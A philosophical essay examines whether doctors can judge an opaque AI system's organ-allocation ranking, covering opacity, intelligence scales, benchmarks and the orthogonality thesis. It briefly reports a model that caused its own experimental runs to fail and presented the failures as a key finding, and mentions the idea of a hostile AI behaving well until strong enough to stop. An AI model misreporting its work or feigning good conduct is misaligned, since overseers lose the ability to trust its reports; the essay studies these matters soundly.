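# Can humans judge the moral and practical reasoning of AI systems they cannot follow?

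## The question and the argument behind it

AI systems now give verdicts on practical and moral questions, such as which patient to treat first, whether to grant a loan, and what a person in a dilemma should do. Many of these verdicts come from computations that nobody can follow from beginning to end, including the engineers who built the system. Since the rise of computer simulation, philosophers of science have asked what people can learn from a process they cannot inspect. Philosophers of religion have long argued over whether a limited mind may find fault with what a far greater one does. Both debates bear on whether people can call a verdict wrong when the system behind it is more intelligent than they are and they cannot follow its reasoning.

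### The organ case

Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients who could receive it. The transplant doctors favour patient A, who is sicker and has waited longer. The hospital's AI system ranks patient B first. The system has a better record than the doctors at predicting who survives a transplant, but it gives no reason for this ranking that they can follow.

The case is invented but plausible. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples of what automated decision systems tell people, including that their bail is refused, their credit card is declined, or a donor organ will go to someone else. The person affected often cannot find out how the system reached such an output. Müller adds that when the system learned from data, experts typically cannot either.

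One argument for telling the doctors to stand down has five steps:

1. All minds fall on a single scale from less to more intelligent.
2. An advanced AI system stands above every human on that scale.
3. A mind far above the human level may act on reasons that humans cannot understand.
4. Humans can judge only reasoning that they understand.
5. What humans cannot judge, they should not overrule.

So the liver goes to B, and the doctors have no standing to call that a mistake.

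### Who defends the steps

None of the writers below defends the whole chain, but each step, or something close to it, has its advocates.

Much of the argument's starting point and conclusion comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He holds that, to the extent that moral questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligence would answer them more accurately than people do, and people could hand many decisions over to it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he turned this into a principle of epistemic deference. As the EA Forum summarises it, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should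 defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

Bostrom also warns in the 2003 paper that an artificial intellect need not have humanlike motives, a point the five steps leave out. His example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might have excellent beliefs and still make terrible choices. The doctors in the hospital would therefore want to know what goal the system is pursuing when it ranks patients. If its designers built it to maximise years of life gained, its superior accuracy about survival does not settle whether years gained should outweigh A's greater need.

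The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the fullest defence of step 3, the claim about reasons beyond human understanding, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argues that for some decisions of an advanced system, no explanation can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. His example is a lender's neural network that weighs a hundred facts about an applicant. A report of all hundred, with their weights, would be useless to a human reader, but a report of only the top two would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. Yampolskiy also treats the ability to understand as something like IQ, and expects humans to be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever tested that high.

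That last move assumes the single scale of step 1, which philosophers have called the linear model of intelligence. The model may well be false of machines with what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, a pattern of abilities and errors unlike the human one. Full accuracy is also a very strict requirement. A doctor who learns only the two most heavily weighted factors in the ranking still knows enough to object if one of them is B's postcode.

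Step 4 has an older counterpart in the philosophy of religion. Suppose a fawn burns to death in a forest fire. Some argue that because nobody can think of a good that would justify God in permitting this, there probably is no such good. Sceptical theists reject the inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, they hold that failing to see something is evidence of its absence only if one would probably have seen it had it been there. A doctor who drops a needle and looks it over has no good reason to declare it free of bacteria, because bacteria would not have changed how it looked. Sceptical theists compare humans before God to an infant before its parents, or to a chess novice who cannot see the purpose of a grandmaster's move.

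This is a serious point in the hospital case. The doctors see no good reason to put B first, but if they would not see one even if it existed, their failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none. Still, the principle is much weaker than step 4. It blocks only the inference from "we see no good reason" to "there is none", so the doctors can still use positive evidence of error. If they discover that the system read another patient's scan as B's, they have such evidence without having followed the system's reasoning. The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the novice at least knows that the grandmaster is trying to win.

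The legal scholar John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* has already drawn the parallel with AI. It quotes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who asks how anyone could reason or bargain with a machine that thinks "in dimensions you can't conceive of". Danaher himself addresses the reverse of the organ case, discussing Bostrom's suggestion that a hostile AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. Apparently good conduct would then be poor evidence of good aims. He also reports critics' objection to sceptical theism, that someone who seriously believes terrible suffering may serve a hidden good seems to lose any clear reason to help a bleeding child they find tied to a tree. Danaher does not say whether sceptical theists can answer this objection.

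Comparing the two applications shows a problem with the five-step argument. If a far greater mind is so hard to understand that a ranking that looks bad may be good, then a ranking that looks good may also be bad. Doctors who accept this cannot call the system right or wrong, and their scepticism gives them no reason to obey it.

A track record could give people a reason to defer to an AI system whose reasoning they cannot follow. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects a view he calls AI Preemptionism, on which users should replace their own reasons with a system's output when the system reliably tracks the truth in some domain. The argument for the view is that if the system is right more often than its users, mixing their judgement into its verdict risks making the result less accurate. Lange objects partly because a good record can hide the fact that the system never considered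 something the user knows, and he would have users weigh the output together with their own evidence. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, take a similar middle position, on which people should heed a superintelligence while exercising their own reason as far as they can.

The track-record argument has most force today in medicine. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that once AI systems surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, practitioners will have a prima facie duty (one that other duties may outweigh) to align their verdicts with the machine's. In 2026 the investor Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel went further in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing,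 prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. Practising physicians sharply disagree, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

This argument does not depend on the AI's reasons being impossible to follow, because overriding the more accurate party does harm on average either way. But it does depend on someone having checked the earlier verdicts, so it is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that people cannot judge what they do not understand. A hospital can count how many patients survived, but it has no comparable count of how often it was fair to pass over the sicker patient.

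### Reasons, explanations and justifications

"Reason" has more than one meaning in step 3, and the argument relies on this ambiguity. Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. Moral reasoning here means the part of practical reasoning that concerns right and wrong and what people owe one another. How long B would live with the new liver is a factual question, but deciding whether that should count for more than A's greater need takes moral reasoning.

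A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent in fact acted. A surgeon might give the liver to B because B's family paid for the new wing, when B would also gain twenty years from it and A only two. The twenty years are a normative reason for choosing B, but they played no part in the surgeon's choice. For an AI system, "motivating reason" can loosely mean whatever consideration actually drove the output, without settling whether machines act for reasons in the full human sense. A system's or a person's *rationale* is the set of considerations that led to the verdict and how they were combined.

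Explanation and justification differ in a similar way. An explanation shows why the ranking came about, while a justification shows that it is right. A mixed-up scan would explain the ranking without justifying it. If an outside specialist later worked out that B was the better choice, that would justify the ranking but not show why it came about.

Yampolskiy conflates explaining a decision with justifying it when he writes that an explanation in its ideal form is a proof that the decision was correct. His example is a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces mate in twelve moves. This proves that the sacrifice was sound, but it may not be why the program played it, since a program can pick a move because the position resembles others in which such moves won.

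Step 3 is easy to accept when it is about motivating reasons, because something we cannot understand might drive a machine's output. But that doesn't justify respecting the output, since faults and biases can be just as hard to understand. Step 3 supports deference only if it is the much larger claim that there are *normative* reasons for putting B first (real considerations in B's favour) that humans are unable to grasp.

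The difference matters to patient A as well. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* argues that an algorithm which takes over work with a social side inherits the social requirements of that work. Its example is a person whose seemingly excellent loan application every bank turns down, and nobody can find out why. Patient A can reasonably ask for a justification, and also for an explanation, if only to make sure that the decision wasn't made for an improper reason.

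### Five things the doctors might judge

Step 4 is about judging reasoning, and step 5 is about not overruling what one cannot judge. But the doctors in the hospital could judge at least five different things.

They can judge the verdict, B before A, against what they know about the two patients. If the system gives an argument for its ranking, they can judge whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows, though a poor argument can still have a true conclusion. They can try to judge the process, the computation that produced the ranking, but for this they need some view of the system's internal workings. They can judge the agent, the system as a whole, by how it performs over many cases and what it appears to aim at. And they can judge the decision to rely on the system by asking the people who made it for their reasons. If the hospital bought a system that nobody had tested on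 liver patients, it decided badly, even if B turns out to have been the right choice.

Judging the process becomes impossible when it is hidden. The other four kinds of judgment become harder, in some cases much harder, but remain possible. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human operator watches the footage, sees no weapon and takes the matter no further. The operator does not know why the system erred and does not need to. The liver ranking is a harder case, because no footage will show who ought to have the organ. Still, the security example shows that step 4 is false as a general rule about verdicts. Read as a rule about processes, step 4 is close to a truism, but then step 5 does not follow from it, because the doctors want to overrule a verdict.

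### Why a process can be opaque

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time *t* if and only if X does not know at *t* all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to trust the result. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Opacity in the ordinary sense therefore depends on the person and the date. The ranking may be opaque to the surgeon but less so to an engineer, or opaque this year and clear the next.

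Humphreys, writing about simulations, already held that science now has "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". This raises what he called the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. He treated it as a problem to work on and did not conclude that evaluation is hopeless.

Sources disagree about how far speed explains why people cannot follow a computation. The blog Crooked Timber (2026) restates Humphreys' idea to mean that the person who must decide cannot survey the steps in time. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies to Humphreys that speed is irrelevant, because people can examine a fast computation afterwards from its records, and that the obstacle is size and complexity. Each is right about a different task. Speed matters when someone must allocate a donor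 liver tonight, because the liver would not stay usable while they read the logs, but it hardly matters for an inquiry next month.

The most widely used classification of opacity, from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), separates deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run. Creel instead classifies transparency by what is known. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn input into output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, with its actual hardware and data. Having one does not guarantee the others. An engineer can trace every artificial neuron's response to an image in a small neural network and still not know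 what rule the network uses to distinguish one kind of image from another. Some faults show up only in the data, so reading the code would never reveal them. For example, courts have used risk scores that draw on a defendant's prior arrests, and where police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores reflect that disparity.

Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that the best way to make a system transparent depends on why it is opaque. For the organ case, it helps to divide Burrell's third form further and add the possibility of a false account, which gives six causes of opacity.

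| Cause | In the organ case | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The vendor will not disclose the model or its training data | Disclosure, by contract or by law |
| Lack of expertise | The doctors cannot read the technical record, but an engineer can | Training, or an engineer who answers to the doctors |
| Sheer size | Every step is open to inspection, and there are billions of them | Nothing removes it entirely; summaries and analysis give partial knowledge |
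| A misleading account | The system prints reasons that did not produce the ranking | Tests of whether the printed reasons match what drove the ranking |
| Concepts not yet translated | The ranking turns on a pattern in blood results for which medicine has no name | Research that finds the pattern and describes it |
| Concepts that cannot be translated | The ranking turns on a pattern that no human terms could express | Nothing, if there are such concepts |

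Removing one obstacle to following an AI system's reasoning can create another. Creel describes LIME, a program that probes a classifier from outside and fits a simple model to its predictions for cases close to the one being explained. This gives doctors a readable rationale for a diagnosis, but the diagnostic system never contained those reasons in that form. A reader who mistakes the simple model for the real process has an explanation small enough to follow, but a misleading one.

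The two bottom rows are the easiest to confuse. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. They count cases where the underlying mathematics or natural laws are not yet known as opaque in principle, even though people may later discover them. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people studying them. If so, training doctors better would not remove it, though building the system differently might.

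Only the last row describes a permanent barrier, which step 3 requires. It is an open question whether anything belongs in that row, that is, whether there are what some philosophers call *alien concepts*. All six causes can look alike to the doctors, who see a ranking but no reason they can follow. Before anyone tells the doctors that the system's reasons are beyond human understanding, the hospital can ask the vendor for the training data, bring in an engineer and check whose scan the system read.

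## Whether humans and machines can be ranked on one scale of intelligence

Step 1 of the argument for telling the doctors to stand down puts all minds on a single scale from less to more intelligent, and step 2 puts an advanced AI system above every human on it. Ranking humans and machines together requires a rule for comparing a mind that is better at some things with a mind that is better at others. Both steps still sound like common sense, because people already call one colleague smarter than another and dogs smarter than hens.

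### Good, Bostrom and the linear model

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines superintelligence in much the same way, but requires it to outdo humans only in "virtually all domains of interest". He also describes a route to it, in which an AI system starts far below the human baseline, reaches approximate parity with it, later matches the combined intellect of humanity, and then passes that too.

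Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote both writers and find that this route relies on a linear model of intelligence. The model describes how minds are ranked, not how fast progress occurs. A graph of an intelligence explosion plots intelligence against time, which requires intelligence to be a single quantity.

The two definitions depend less on a common scale than the route does. A machine that outperforms every person at every intellectual activity is ahead of them however one weighs the activities. A common scale is needed only when a machine is better at some activities and worse at others, as it presumably would be at Bostrom's point of approximate parity. The phrase "virtually all domains" also leaves room for exceptions, and deciding who should get a liver could be one of them.

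### Legg and Hutter's formula

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define such a scale exactly. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they start from an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. The other symbols mean the following:

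- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and reacts to its actions. Chess is one, and so is a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
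- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ_μ adds up the weighted rewards over all computable environments whose rewards respect the cap.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. They want a test that rewards agents, on average, for reasoning this way.

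The formula produces sensible scores in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low because it can do nothing else. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, and mostly repeats those actions, scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest. No program can compute K exactly, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score for a doctor or a chatbot.

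A deeper problem is that the ranking can depend on the choice of reference machine. Suppose that on one machine a simple maze takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 20. The maze then counts 1,024 times as much as chess. On another machine, with the rules of chess built into its basic instructions, chess might take 10 bits and the maze 20. The weights would then swap, and a maze-solver and a chess-player might change places in the ranking.

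Legg and Hutter reply that K is nearly independent of the machine, because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that number is small for reasonable machines. This is true of K, but their formula uses K in an exponent, so a ten-bit difference that hardly matters to the length of a million-bit program can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum. AIXI can score close to the minimum when the test uses a different reference machine from AIXI's own. For example, suppose an environment gives full reward for ever after one first move and no reward after the other. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the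 total weight, agents that make the right first move score above 0.999 and all others score below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

Leike and Hutter accept that machines like these are unnatural, and nobody would propose using one to compare a doctor with a computer. But excluding them requires a test for which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter knew of none that worked. They conclude that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective".

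Even if the choice of machine were uncontroversial, the score would measure little of an agent's skill in a hospital. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost completely on its performance in those at or below 100 bits. A transplant ward would surely take more than 100 bits to describe, so skill there would barely affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to using Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight, because a preference for simple explanations does not obviously make success in simple worlds more important.

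The formula also takes rewards as given, so a high score means that an agent is good at getting whatever the environment rewards. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

### Chollet's alternative

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence for all minds. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much it practiced and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they did not know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

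Leike and Hutter note that a computer could get close to the maximum Legg–Hutter score by looking up each answer in a finite stored list of the first moves AIXI would make. By Chollet's standard, however, this would show preparation rather than intelligence, since developers can "buy" as much skill at a given task as they like if they have no limit on built-in knowledge or training data.

Chollet measures intelligence relative to a chosen range of tasks, and he argues for the human range because it is the only one people can meaningfully assess. He therefore proposed puzzles that assume only what humans know from birth or learn very early, such as basic number and geometry, and the fact that objects persist and some things pursue goals. These puzzles became the ARC tests, which for years were a favourite example of tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. That example is now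 out of date, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on a recent version, ARC-AGI-3. The score does not show how much knowledge and training went into achieving it, and Chollet's definition takes both into account.

Intelligence has at least two serious definitions, efficient learning and acquired skill, and they can rank the same systems differently. Efficient learning is worth measuring in a system that will face new problems. But acquired skill matters more when a task must be done now, as when a patient needs a surgeon who can already perform the operation.

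### The case against any single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that no improved formula will solve the problem. They roughly share Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, with more general intelligence covering a broader range of goals and environments. But they deny that anyone can add up the results in a non-arbitrary way.

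They first criticize "human-level intelligence", the midpoint of the usual scale, as a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people stop counting an achievement as evidence of intelligence once machines manage it, as happened with chess. It is vague because nobody has settled how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. It is arguably unprincipled because it measures intelligence against a single species. Humans learn languages easily, but have a tiny working memory, do arithmetic slowly and cannot sense electric fields in water.

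One could try to rank humans and machines on a single scale by listing all types of task, giving each a weight and computing a total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a "Model X" that does this and assigns some system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. A single scale would make sense if one underlying capacity drove performance on every task, but they doubt that such a capacity exists. Seeing the shape and position of objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take very complex processing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to treat the two as amounts of the same thing.

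They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", AI systems that far exceed humans in some respects and fall well short in others. Her examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, which already surpass people in various ways but have struggled with tasks as basic as counting. Engineers would have to "dumb down" such a system's best skills to make it behave like a normal human. Schneider warns that people who expect a humanlike machine to arrive before a superintelligent one may be caught off guard.

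Chilson and Schwitzgebel's term "strange intelligence" describes a mind by how much it differs from ours. An octopus is stranger than a dog, and an AI system is stranger than either, since it has no body to feed and did not evolve. A stranger mind is not necessarily an inferior one. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, much as people are subject to optical illusions, and the mistake alone does not show that it lacks general ability.

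The doctors in the hospital cannot infer from one absurd answer about the ward's rota that the system predicts survival badly, and the vendor cannot infer from a high score on an IQ test that it allocates organs well.

### Why some rankings survive

The weights are arbitrary, as a numerical example shows. Suppose three systems take tests in forecasting survival, explaining a decision to a family, and reading scans, each scored out of 100.

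| System | Forecasting | Explaining | Scans | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 67.5 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 60 | 63.3 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 70 | 83.3 | 86.25 |

A is 40 points better than B at forecasting and 50 points worse at explaining, and they tie on the scans, so B is ahead when the three tasks have equal weight. A is ahead if forecasting counts for half and the other tasks for a quarter each. In general, A leads whenever forecasting has more than 1.25 times the weight of explaining. The scores don't determine which weights the hospital should use.

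C, however, beats A and B on every task, so it ranks above both under any positive weights. The three systems form a partial order, meaning that only some pairs can be ranked. One can therefore reject step 1 and still accept some claims that one mind is more capable than another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves make such a claim when they say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

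A defender of step 2 could say that an advanced AI system will be like C. This is possible, and close to what Good and Bostrom meant. But C's lead depends on which tasks are on the list. If we add a fourth task at which A beats C, such as noticing that a patient is frightened, and give it enough weight, A is ahead again. The longer and more varied the list, the harder it is for anyone to lead on every task.

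### The reply from correlation

Defenders of a single scale have a better reply than C. If minds that are good at one task are usually good at the others, systems like A and B will be rare and the choice of weights will hardly matter.

There is strong evidence for this in humans. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Statisticians usually extract such a factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation among people. It also cites work in which independently assembled sets of tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95.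 Model X and Model Y may well agree for humans, then.

Researchers have since run the same analysis on language models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as the tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, more than is usual in humans. Krakauer's general factor accounted for 90 per cent, for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, coding and science. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh also found one general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

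Analyses differ on how many factors explain the models' scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with the three that Burnell and colleagues found in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the three-factor study covered only 29 models, and that even in that study the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. So the models' scores tend to rise together, but the number of factors depends on which models and tests the researchers choose.

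The general factor in models may also be partly an artefact. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and Krakauer notes that this inflates the correlations. Similarly, shoe size would predict vocabulary in a sample of children aged three to sixteen, because both increase with age. Models also learn from overlapping text, and developers work to raise their scores on known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac add that the benchmarks they used may have been too similar.

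Krakauer tried to reduce the effect of time by analysing shorter periods separately. On a set of four benchmarks, the general factor's share of the variation peaked at 92 per cent, among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It fell to 64 per cent from September 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. The fall would fit a growing division between models good at long reasoning and models good at recalling a lot. But the later figure comes from just four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

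The larger difficulty for step 1 is that a general factor among models does not put humans on the same scale. It means that models which beat other models at one task tend to beat them at others. Comparing a model with a doctor on one scale requires the same tasks to be hard for both humans and machines, which is often not the case.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested this with a game in which a player opens boxes to find a hidden token. The token never returns to a box where it has already been, so a good player keeps track of which boxes to rule out. Eleven people scored about 0.9 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so the hard part for them was remembering. The models had the full record from the start, yet several dropped close to zero on a harder version that used pictures. GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description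 with no new information. On abstract pattern puzzles, people did much better with pictures than with text, while models did better with text. The human groups were small and newer models have since come out, so the size of the gaps may have changed. But a single difficulty scale for people and models is a strong assumption, because a test-maker could put either ahead by choosing pictures or text.

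### How the capabilities index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, places AI models on a single scale. According to its overview, the index combines 41 benchmarks to compare models that were never tested on the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, sets out the method in full. The method resembles one that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

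Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results together. The group fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

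The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an index of 150 should score about 72 per cent on ARC-AGI and 59 per cent on WeirdML. A model at 140 should score 25 and 39 per cent. ARC-AGI separates these two models more sharply, so it provides more information about which is ahead.

The formula assumes a single scale, since it gives each model only one value of C. The evidence for this assumption is how well the formula fits. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, predicted scores match actual scores very closely, and the main remaining pattern is one that the post names after Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI has also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. These results are good evidence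 that the index usefully summarizes how models do on benchmarks.

The index still depends on which benchmarks people choose. Epoch AI does not set their difficulty by hand, but adding ten mathematics tests would favour models that are good at mathematics. The group warns that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable within their domain. A program trained only to predict transplant survival might therefore rank near the bottom and still be the one to consult about the liver.

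Even the leading general models can change order depending on the subject tested. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The two models follow the same pattern as A and B in the table, though with much smaller gaps. The published figures also vary slightly. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Fable 5.1 an index of 166, but they still place it below GPT-6 Astra, which is level with Claude Opus 5.5.

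### The uneven profile of late 2026

AI systems perform less evenly on tests built from real work than on most benchmarks, which mostly consist of questions with clear answers. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

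This is very fast progress, and the 2025 figure is now badly out of date. The mix of abilities is also odd by human standards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that reaches research level. A person with that score would be a remarkable mathematician, and we might expect them to complete more than a fifth of ordinary freelance jobs.

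*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI also tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked them by the standards it applies to its employees. In October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

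The group repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, which is work the group would accept from its own staff. Even the two models that scored highest on the capabilities index fell short.

These results count against step 2 as a claim about current systems, because that step puts the system above *every* human, and a few Epoch AI employees were still better at their own jobs. The results do not place the models below humans in general, because the tests come from one small organisation and most people would also fail to meet its standard for its own researchers.

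The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI systems. This is compatible with the high correlations between benchmarks, which compare average scores across many models and are weak evidence of whether one model that solves a given problem will also solve a slight variation of it. Mitchell also describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately but for the wrong reason. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often placed one beside malignant lesions.

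Some of Mitchell's other examples are arithmetic slips by older models, and the pattern of errors has since changed. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but says that the unevenness is harder to describe because it no longer consists of simple errors. It is presumably also harder for users to notice.

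### Superiority at what

The argument for deferring to the hospital's system does not depend on steps 1 and 2. It depends only on the claim that the system is better than these doctors at the judgement in dispute. If that claim is true, it does not matter that the system can't design a good chart, or that no formula ranks it against an octopus. Ranking first on every index would not justify deferring to the system if the claim were false.

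Rejecting a single scale of intelligence therefore does not refute the argument, but its defender now has to show that a system is better than humans at a particular task. Calling a system "more intelligent than any human" seems to justify deferring to it on everything. If the claim is only that it better predicts who survives a transplant, that is a reason to defer to it on survival, and the hospital can check the claim against its records. The claim has to be about the particular system and kind of patient, since a good record with adults may not carry over to children.

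But survival is only part of the choice between A and B. To be better than the doctors at the whole decision, the system would also have to be at least as good as they are at the moral part. Otherwise, someone would have to decide how much the moral part counts against better forecasts. Ability in mathematics tends to go with ability in coding, but researchers found such correlations by marking answers against a key. Moral questions like this one have no answer key, so the same method can't show whether general ability extends to them.

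## Whether a more intelligent reasoner would have a better or a different morality

A very intelligent AI system might still pursue a bad goal, though many people expect wisdom to come with intelligence. If they are right, a hospital's AI system that reasons better than the doctors about everything else would also judge better who should get a donated liver. People could then trust its moral judgments because it did well on other questions, without having to check the moral judgments themselves. A more intelligent system might also have a morality of its own, and then it is unclear by whose standards anyone could call it better or worse than ours.

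### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes the best-known case against expecting intelligence to produce good goals. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

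Bostrom's argument that a more intelligent reasoner need not have better morals depends largely on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A route planner finds the quickest way to an address just as well for a burglar as for a doctor, and a better route planner is no more likely to reject the burglar's request.

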